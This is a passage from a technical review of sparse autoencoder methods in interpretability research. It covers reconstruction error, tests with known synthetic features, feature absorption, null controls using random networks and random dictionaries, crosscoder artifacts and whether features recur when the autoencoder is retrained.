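and measured how much of the error the linear part $Bx + c$ explained on tokens not used for fitting. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the share ranged from 15% to 72%. Another regression explained most of the variation in the error's squared length, usually 70–95%.

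A large linear part means the SAE consistently leaves out the same directions. Some of the linear part could come from shrinkage, since the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation (a cosine similarity of 1), and the actual similarity was about 0.5.

The remainder $r$ is harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, even though the total error fell. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for a better sparse code for each activation. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed $r$, so a weak encoder is probably not its main cause. They also trained new SAEs on $r$ and on the linear part separately. The SAEs trained on $r$ reconstructed their target less well, and their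 features were about five percentage points less interpretable. This is consistent with $r$ containing fewer features that a wider SAE could learn.

The regression takes little enough compute to run as a routine check. If it explains much of the error, a wider SAE may find the missing directions, but if it explains little, adding features may not help. Both the explained and unexplained parts of the error matter, because restoring each one reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a small trial SAE can show in advance where a large one will do badly.

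### A test with known features

In their synthetic experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated each activation from a known formula:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

The $f_i$ are 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions. Each $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and otherwise 0, independently of the others, and the strength $c_i$ is a random number typically near 1. In one version, every feature had the same probability, 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities had a long tail, from about three in a million to 6%. Both versions had an average of 20 active features. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so a wrong choice of either number could not explain a failure.

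Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so the number of active features can vary between inputs. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first features must also reconstruct the input without the later ones. For each true feature, the researchers looked for the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to it.

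When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. When feature frequencies were long-tailed, all four methods reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

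The features recovered in the long-tailed version were almost all among the most common. Because the features are independent and have similar strengths, each contributes variance roughly in proportion to $p_i$. The most common 9% therefore account for about 59% of the variance, and the rarer half for only 0.7%. An SAE could miss that half and still have an explained variance of 0.99 if it reconstructed everything else perfectly. Rare features also get fewer training updates.

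Differences in feature frequency cannot explain the failures when all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded in that setting because it strictly limits the number of active latents on every input, which left less room for alternative representations. That advantage may not carry over to language models, since a TopK SAE on real activations scored only moderately better than versions with parts frozen at random values.

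Real features are correlated, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that this would make recovery even harder. On SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated, TopK SAEs again recovered features best, and the other kinds again combined high explained variance with poor recovery. However, the original test may be unusually hard because it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 80 to 320 in 2,304. The test shows that an SAE can reach an explained variance of 0.71 while missing more than 90% of the features, but it does not estimate how many a typical SAE misses.

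*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* shows in a theoretical analysis that even a correct dictionary does not guarantee that the right features are found. Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, but they differ in which features are present.

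### Feature absorption

Rewarding sparsity can make an SAE learn the wrong features. Suppose a model has one direction for words starting with S and another for snakes, and adds both on the token "snake". A correct SAE uses two features for this token. Another SAE could add the "starts with S" direction to its snake feature and leave its "starts with S" feature inactive on this token. Training favours the second SAE because it gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature.

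Researchers call this *feature absorption*. It causes a feature that appears to mean "starts with S" to have unpredictable exceptions. A user who relied on the feature to find all such words would miss "snake", and the feature's own examples would not reveal the gap.

In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) describe a check that uses the first letters of words because the correct answer is always known. The check looks for words on which the expected letter feature is inactive, then tests whether an unrelated feature carries the missing information. They stress that average scores are a poor substitute because a reconstruction score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of features behave incorrectly, if the rest compensate.

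The check covers only concepts for which the user has labels, and a low absorption rate for letters does not guarantee a low rate for a concept such as deception. Reducing absorption also does not fix every other problem. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) credit Matryoshka SAEs with substantial progress on absorption, but Matryoshka SAEs were among those that recovered only 7–9% of the features in the synthetic test.

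### A wrongly set L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE mixes features together when its L0 is below the true number of active features. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0, as if any sufficiently low L0 were acceptable.

An SAE can reconstruct its inputs better with a wrong direction than with the correct one. For example, suppose the data has two perpendicular features of length 1, where the first is always present and the second is present half the time. If the SAE can use only one feature per input, the correct direction for the first leaves a squared error of 0 when that feature is alone and 1 when both are present, an average of 0.5. A direction halfway between the two matches neither feature but halves the average error to 0.25, because it leaves an error of 0.5 when the first is alone and 0 when both are present.

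Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in synthetic data with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. In a smaller test, they started an SAE at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away from that solution. Features that tended to occur together became mixed, and those that rarely did picked up negative amounts of each other. An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but many features remained correct.

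A user who chose the SAE with the lowest error would therefore have rejected the correct one.

The proposed check relies on the fact that an unmixed feature should have little in common with most inputs:

1. Take $b$ inputs and subtract the decoder bias from each.
2. Compute the dot product of every input with every decoder direction.
3. Sort all the results from largest to smallest and read off the value at position $n \times b$, where $n$ is larger than any plausible L0 but at most about half the number of features.

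Mixed features make this value high because many of them partly match any given input. In the synthetic data, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both $n = 12$ and $n = 18$. The average cosine similarity between decoder directions also worked. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 indicated by the check also gave the best sparse probing results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

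The check has no fixed threshold for judging a single SAE, so the user has to train several with different values of L0 and see which gives the lowest value. This takes more compute than measuring reconstruction. Real features probably overlap, unlike the perpendicular synthetic ones, so even a correct dictionary might have a high value.

### New inputs and changed models

Reconstruction error may be more useful as an alarm when someone applies a finished SAE to new data. It needs no labels or second training run. A user could record the errors on held-out text similar to the training data, then flag new tokens with errors above the 99th percentile of those errors. About 1% of ordinary tokens would exceed this limit, so a much higher rate would be the warning sign. The user could refine this with the regression used by Engels and colleagues, flagging tokens whose error is much larger than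 their activation predicts.

For chat models, the quality of an SAE can depend heavily on how well its training data matches the model's use. Developers usually train SAEs on documents joined and cut into blocks of equal length, so a token's activation can depend on an unrelated earlier document. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, instead processed each conversation separately. The squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.65, compared with 5.20 for a baseline trained on blocks. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 21.1% of the features were high-quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two baselines. One of these baselines used the same conversations joined into blocks, so the arrangement of the data mattered as well as its content.

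The model itself can also change after SAE training. *Pruning* sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. If pruning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and the layer's input is $u$, the average squared change in the activation is $\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta W u\rVert^2$. Gupte and colleagues proved that

$$\text{error after pruning} \le \left(\sqrt{\text{error before}} + (1+K)\,\varepsilon\right)^2$$

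where both errors are average squared errors and $K$ is the largest factor by which the SAE can magnify a difference between two inputs. The bound suggests that pruning should avoid changes along directions in which the layer's inputs are large. Methods that take the inputs into account did preserve SAE behaviour better than simply removing the smallest weights, and the middle layers were the most sensitive. The bound does not strictly cover JumpReLU SAEs, though, because a feature's strength jumps at its threshold and no finite $K$ exists.

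An alarm based on reconstruction error can still miss the loss of important information. Smith, Rajamanoharan and their colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise prompts with harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks (phrasings designed to get round a model's refusals). A linear probe on the original activations remained almost perfect. Training the probe on SAE reconstructions instead reduced its performance by only 0.0018 on ordinary test data, but by 0.048 on the new prompts. After further training of the SAE on chat data, the drop on the new prompts was still 0.039.

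An SAE can drop a feature with little effect on its total reconstruction error. If the direction for harmful intent accounts for 0.1% of the variance, dropping it completely would lower explained variance by only 0.001.

Smith and colleagues also found that probes using a few SAE features did worse on the new prompts than a linear probe on the activations. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not make such probes generalise better. His objection does not affect the comparison between activations and reconstructions, which directly measures how much usable information the SAE has lost.

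## Would a random network or a random dictionary have given the same finding?

A score of 0.85 means little unless the user knows what the same analysis would score with nothing to find. A *null control* measures this by repeating the whole analysis on something known to lack the structure in question, such as a network with random weights. The user then compares the two results.

### The dead salmon and the random BERT

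The dead salmon was a null control for brain imaging. A typical scan divides the brain into 130,000 small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. At the 5% level, about 6,500 of them would pass the test by chance in a brain with no activity. Bennett, Baird and colleagues noted in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009) that investigators often ignored the need to correct for this.

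The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 130,000 voxels, a voxel passes only if its p-value is below 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it can miss real but weak effects. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ results. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the accepted results are false alarms.

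After correction for the number of tests, no active regions remained in the salmon. *Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, points out that the famous picture shows the uncorrected result and that the corrected one appears only in the text. People still cite the salmon as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although the study was meant to show that researchers should make this correction.

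*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar case in a language model. The researchers gave BERT, an early language model from Google, random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They measured how strongly the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive, and some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level. They also trained a probe on the averaged activations, and it predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

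The correlations resemble the salmon result. They are weak, and the researchers do not expect them to survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe, however, succeeds because even a random network turns the same word into a similar vector each time. The average activation therefore carries information about which words a sentence contains, and words like "wonderful" and "awful" are good clues to sentiment. This association between activations and sentiment is real, so no correction can remove it, and more data would only make it more significant. A user who saw such a result in a trained network might wrongly conclude that training had produced the representation, and could discover the mistake only by comparing the trained network with a random one.

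### A test against random networks

The paper turns this comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures success, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out text.
2. Compute it for the real network, giving $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Build $B$ null networks, for instance by drawing new random weights, and repeat the entire analysis on each one, giving $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$.
4. Compute the p-value from the number of null networks that did at least as well:

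$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 counts the real network among the draws, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any $B$. If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the real one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 with 20 networks and 0.0099 with 100.

The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. In the first task, probes on the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Their above-chance accuracy was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something, since the margin over the random networks grew in the later layers and the probes had only 1,000 sentences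 to learn from.

In the second task, predicting parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it comes from the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. The null networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, so the trained model had built some spatial structure of its own. Someone who compared the probe only with random guessing would also have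 credited the layers with everything the embeddings already contained.

Users who test many layers or features still need a correction. BERT has 12 layers, and a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests requires a p-value below 0.0042. No layer could reach that level with 100 random networks, because it takes at least 239. Users can instead let $T$ be the best score over all the layers of a network. Each random network then gets the same number of chances as the real one, and 19 random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. However, the result applies to the network's best layer, not to each layer separately.

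### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null besides a completely random network. They differ in what they preserve, so a finding can survive one and fail another:

| Null control | What it preserves | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The text and the architecture | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
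| Layers random, embeddings trained | What the model learned about single tokens | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block of layers reset | The rest of the trained network | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations randomly rotated | Distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on particular directions? |
| Early training checkpoint | The architecture and the first part of training | Does the finding depend on later training? |
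| Labels shuffled | The network and its activations | Is the link with the labels stronger than chance? |

Some nulls are uninformative for some methods. If a user rotates the activations and then trains a new linear probe, the probe can undo the rotation and will do just as well as before. Rotation is a useful null for claims about individual neurons, or for an already trained probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE) applied to the rotated activations. Resetting one block gives the layers after it inputs unlike any they received in training, so a finding may disappear because of the general disruption.

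Several of these nulls take no more compute than running the model once. Testing an SAE takes more, because the user must train a new SAE for each random network. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE on 500 million tokens, so a test with 19 random networks would take about 230 GPU-hours at that rate.

### Earlier controls for saliency maps and probes

Researchers first used randomised controls on older tools, such as saliency maps. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks and found that the maps could still look plausible. A map that hardly changes when the weights do cannot explain what the network learned, and may only trace the edges in the picture.

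A map can pass this check by changing completely when the weights are randomized, yet still highlight the wrong pixels. It can also fail by staying the same for a harmless reason, such as when the images leave few alternatives. For example, almost any sensible map of a white digit on a black background will highlight the digit.

One worry about probes was that a flexible classifier could learn the answers by itself. In a *control task*, the researcher gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label and trains the probe to predict it. A probe that does as well on these labels as on parts of speech may only be memorising words. However, this comparison mostly measures the probe, because a powerful probe can memorise arbitrary labels even if the network represents parts of speech clearly. A large gap in performance between the two tasks also doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Amnesic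 probing* tests this by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they trained TopK SAEs at many layers, usually on 100 million tokens, and did the same for three randomised versions:

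- In the first, they replaced every weight matrix, including the embeddings, with random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings.
- The third was the model as it stood before its first training step.

They also included a control designed to fail. They kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared, so no token had a consistent meaning.

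A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, it judged whether the marked tokens in a passage were tokens where the feature was active. Guessing would score 0.5. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models.

The match was less close for the model before its first training step, perhaps because training changes the typical size of the weights. Heap and colleagues had preserved that size in the other two versions. A null network may therefore be too weak a baseline if its weights differ in size from the real network's.

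One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over the passages where the feature is most active. The *token entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and a feature spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. Entropy alone is not a useful quality score, because the control with random embeddings also had consistently high entropy. Its features were spread over many tokens because they had no consistent meaning.

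Scores on random networks have not always been so high. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran the same control on a one-layer model, and the scores clearly separated the trained network from the random one. Many features of the random network were active on a single token, and the team could not make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues likewise found that randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower than the trained versions, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. In a study of models trained on chess games, SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The outcome of a null control therefore depends on the model and the data, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

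### Why random networks score well

One reply to these results is that the SAEs on random networks worked correctly, because the structure they found was real. Heap and colleagues show how this could happen. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ lists their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

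$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\,\text{noise}$$

Like $x$, $Wx$ is a sum of a few directions, with the same strengths $z$. Only the directions differ, so an SAE trained on $Wx$ could recover the same features as in the input. Language is a natural example of such sparse input, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence.

A random network may also create sparse structure of its own. Heap and colleagues passed structured data, built from a few active features, and pure noise through a small random network. Before this step, SAEs could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the noise, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. They leave open whether structure preserved from the data or structure created by the network matters more in random transformers.

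Either explanation justifies the SAE but not the usual conclusion drawn from its features. A feature that would also appear in a random network is evidence about the text or the architecture, not about what the model learned.

The scoring method may also be at fault. A feature that is active on one particular word is the easiest to describe, and a language model can check the description almost perfectly, so a dictionary containing only such features will score well. The low entropy of the random networks' features supports this explanation. Comparing features of similar entropy, or using a harder scoring task, might separate the trained networks from the random ones.

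Equal average scores also do not mean that every feature of the trained model is spurious. If 90% of the features from each network, trained and random, pass some threshold, anywhere from none to all of the trained network's features could be spurious, because spurious and genuine features may pass equally often. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. Their result means that a high average score is not evidence that a feature is genuine, so the user needs other evidence.

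The feature's effect on the model's behaviour is one source of such evidence. A random network is not a useful null for this effect, because it produces nonsense with or without an intervention.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted designs:

- With a *frozen decoder*, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder and biases learn.
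- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine which inputs each feature responds to, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen design came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 (its final value was 0.86), although most of its decoder directions had hardly moved.

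The researchers trained all the designs on 500 million tokens, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They evaluated reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, they scored automated descriptions of 200 features. Sparse probing tested how well the single best feature could identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Causal editing tested whether changing some features could make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris.

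In the paper's headline comparison, the frozen designs came close to ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, the last two figures come from different frozen designs. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token, the full results were:

| Design | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
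|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single frozen design matched the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen SAE was nearly as interpretable as the trained one, but only about 30% of the features in the frozen-encoder SAE had interpretability scores above 0.7.

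The sparse probing results are another example of the multiple comparisons problem. The test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and with that many to choose from, some will be related to the concept even if their directions are random. A dictionary of fixed random directions scores 0.69, so a score of 0.72 is much weaker evidence of a learned feature than it would seem when compared only with the 0.50 expected from guessing.

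The baseline for the causal editing score is about 0.5 rather than 0. The score averages success in changing the chosen fact and success in preserving the others, and an edit that did nothing would fail completely on the first and succeed completely on the second. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B collapsed during training, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score no better than guessing, but it still scored 0.485 for causal editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527. On that layer and on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, all the designs scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the similarity of their scores there is not informative. On layer 12, where editing worked, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, which is close to the score for doing nothing.

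Trained SAEs also outperformed frozen ones more often than you would expect from the headline figures. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs on each measure, with three seeds per design. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are too imprecise to show that the designs perform equally well.

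One objection to the soft-frozen design is that it can still learn. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point consists of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which training can choose freely. If training points that perpendicular part at a true feature, the vector will have a similarity of about 0.6 to the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

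Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any of the 73,728 vectors starts close enough to a given feature to match it exactly. This rules out exact recovery but not partial alignment. Under a stricter cosine-similarity limit of 0.95, which still allows a perpendicular component of 0.31, sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. But freezing the directions completely reduced causal editing to 0.55, so modest learning in the decoder probably explains much of the soft-frozen SAE's success on that task.

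The frozen encoder and decoder are more convincing nulls, but the other half of the SAE is still trained in each case. The best frozen decoder also used directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so its random directions still contained some information about the model. These designs are best used to measure how much each score depends on learning a particular part of the SAE. If a score hardly drops when that part is random, it is poor evidence that the part has learned something meaningful.

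### Features wrongly assigned to one model

Researchers also use SAEs to study what fine-tuning changes in a model. A *crosscoder* is an SAE trained jointly on two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each feature has one strength $f_j$ for both models but a separate decoder direction for each:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

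A crosscoder feature's base direction can have a length near zero even when the concept is not new in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 3,176 "chat-only" features, meaning those with near-zero base directions, but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

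They trace the errors to the sparsity penalty, which adds $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ to the loss for each feature. One consequence is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has strength 1 when active and contributes a vector of length 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With a penalty weight of 1, training sets the decoder length $c$ to minimise $(a-c)^2 + c$, where $a$ is the true length. This gives $c = a - 0.5$, or zero if $a$ is below 0.5. The chat direction therefore ends up with length 1.5 and the base direction with length 0, although the concept is present in both models.

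The other error is *latent decoupling*, in which other features reconstruct the concept in the base model. For example, the crosscoder might use one chat-only feature and one base-only feature for the same concept. The penalty adds up the lengths of the directions, so two separate features get the same penalty as one shared feature, and training does not favor the shared one.

To find these errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a feature's chat direction is present in each model's activations. Their method, *Latent Scaling*, looks for the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits the activations $h$. Ordinary least squares gives

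$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

where the sums run over the inputs $x_i$. The ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a feature that is specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both.

Applying the same formula separately to the reconstructions and the reconstruction errors identifies the cause. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error. In the example above, that error contains 0.4 of the feature and the chat model's error contains 0.5, so the ratio for the errors is 0.8. After latent decoupling, the concept appears in the base model's reconstruction instead. Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-specific only if the ratio is below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

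A crosscoder with the BatchTopK sparsity rule largely avoided both problems, and most of its chat-only features passed the check. BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a direction, and representing one concept with two features uses up two of the limited number of active features.

An intervention supported the check. The researchers added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. They used 3,176 features from each crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific by decoder length closed 50% of the gap in the first few tokens of a response, while the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, decoder length did not identify the features that best closed the gap, but Latent Scaling did, and those features closed nearly as much of it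 as the best ones from BatchTopK.

Comparing a model with itself is a null control for crosscoders. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) built a crosscoder to detect small differences between models, which increases the risk of reporting false ones. They ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured each feature's decoder length in one copy as a share of its total length in both. For the features meant to capture differences, this share stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. None of these features passed their checks for an effect on the model's behaviour.

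A null test that compares two identical models is easy to pass, because their activations are identical and crosscoder training has no difference to exaggerate. It could expose latent decoupling in a standard crosscoder, but not complete shrinkage, which occurs when a concept is weaker in one model than in the other. Comparing two copies fine-tuned separately on harmless text would be a stricter test, because their activations would differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study.

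## Do the same features come back when the tool is retrained?

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new seed is the closest equivalent to running a second chain. A feature that appears in only one of the two runs may be an artifact of the random seed.

### Matching features before comparing them

R-hat compares the same named quantity, such as the effect of a drug, across chains. But an SAE's features are in arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose (2025) had to match features across runs before comparing them in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

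Researchers usually match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. *Nearest-neighbour matching* gives each feature in run A the most similar feature in run B, even if another feature has already taken it. *One-to-one matching* uses every feature once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose each run has two features with these similarities:

| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
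|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, with an average similarity of 0.875. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their similarities total 1.65, compared with 1.20 for the other pairing. The average is then 0.825.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying every possible pairing, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. In practice, the choice of method makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods produced sets of matched features that overlapped by 98%.

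Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, turn one-to-one matching into a score for the whole dictionary, the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $n$ directions each, $a_i$ and $a'_j$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

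where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. A score of 1 means that the two runs found the same directions, apart from order, scale and sign. Ignoring the sign is slightly too generous for SAEs, in which two opposite directions are different features.

PW-MCC is an average, so it can also hide how the agreement is distributed. It is 0.80 if every pair of features has a similarity of 0.80, and also if three quarters of the pairs match exactly and the rest have a similarity of 0.2.

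### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

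Even among nine sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap between SAEs, while longer training increased it.

Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other run had a different meaning and a similarity of only 0.10. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature will recur, and any single run probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a universal list of the model's features.

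Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. This does not contradict the 42%, because PW-MCC is an average similarity and the 42% is the share of features above a similarity threshold. Their dictionaries were also half the size of those behind the 42%, and they had picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

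Agreement depended strongly on how often a feature was active. The rarest group of features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most common group had 0.96. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how similar the automated descriptions of matched features were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs with the least similar directions averaged 1.7.

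### The case for a standard consistency score

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Labelling thousands of features takes a lot of work, which others can reuse only if the features come back. Researchers who switch a feature off or amplify it also assume that it is more than an accident of one run. Consistency can also help in choosing $k$, the number of active features. Reconstruction keeps improving as $k$ grows, but in Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, consistency fell when $k$ was too small or too large.

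Checking whether features return after retraining takes a modest amount of compute for anyone developing a training method, because two or three runs gave a stable average. The paper accepts that longer training may be a better use of compute in a one-off study, but argues that the researcher should then list the missing check as a limitation.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) answer several objections in *Position*, an earlier version of the paper. One objection is that features only need to be useful. They reply that a useful decomposition is more useful if it is stable. Another is that demanding stability could discourage exploration. They agree that single runs are fine for exploring, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability. Some researchers consider circuits more important than individual features, but a circuit is hard to verify if its features change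 from run to run.

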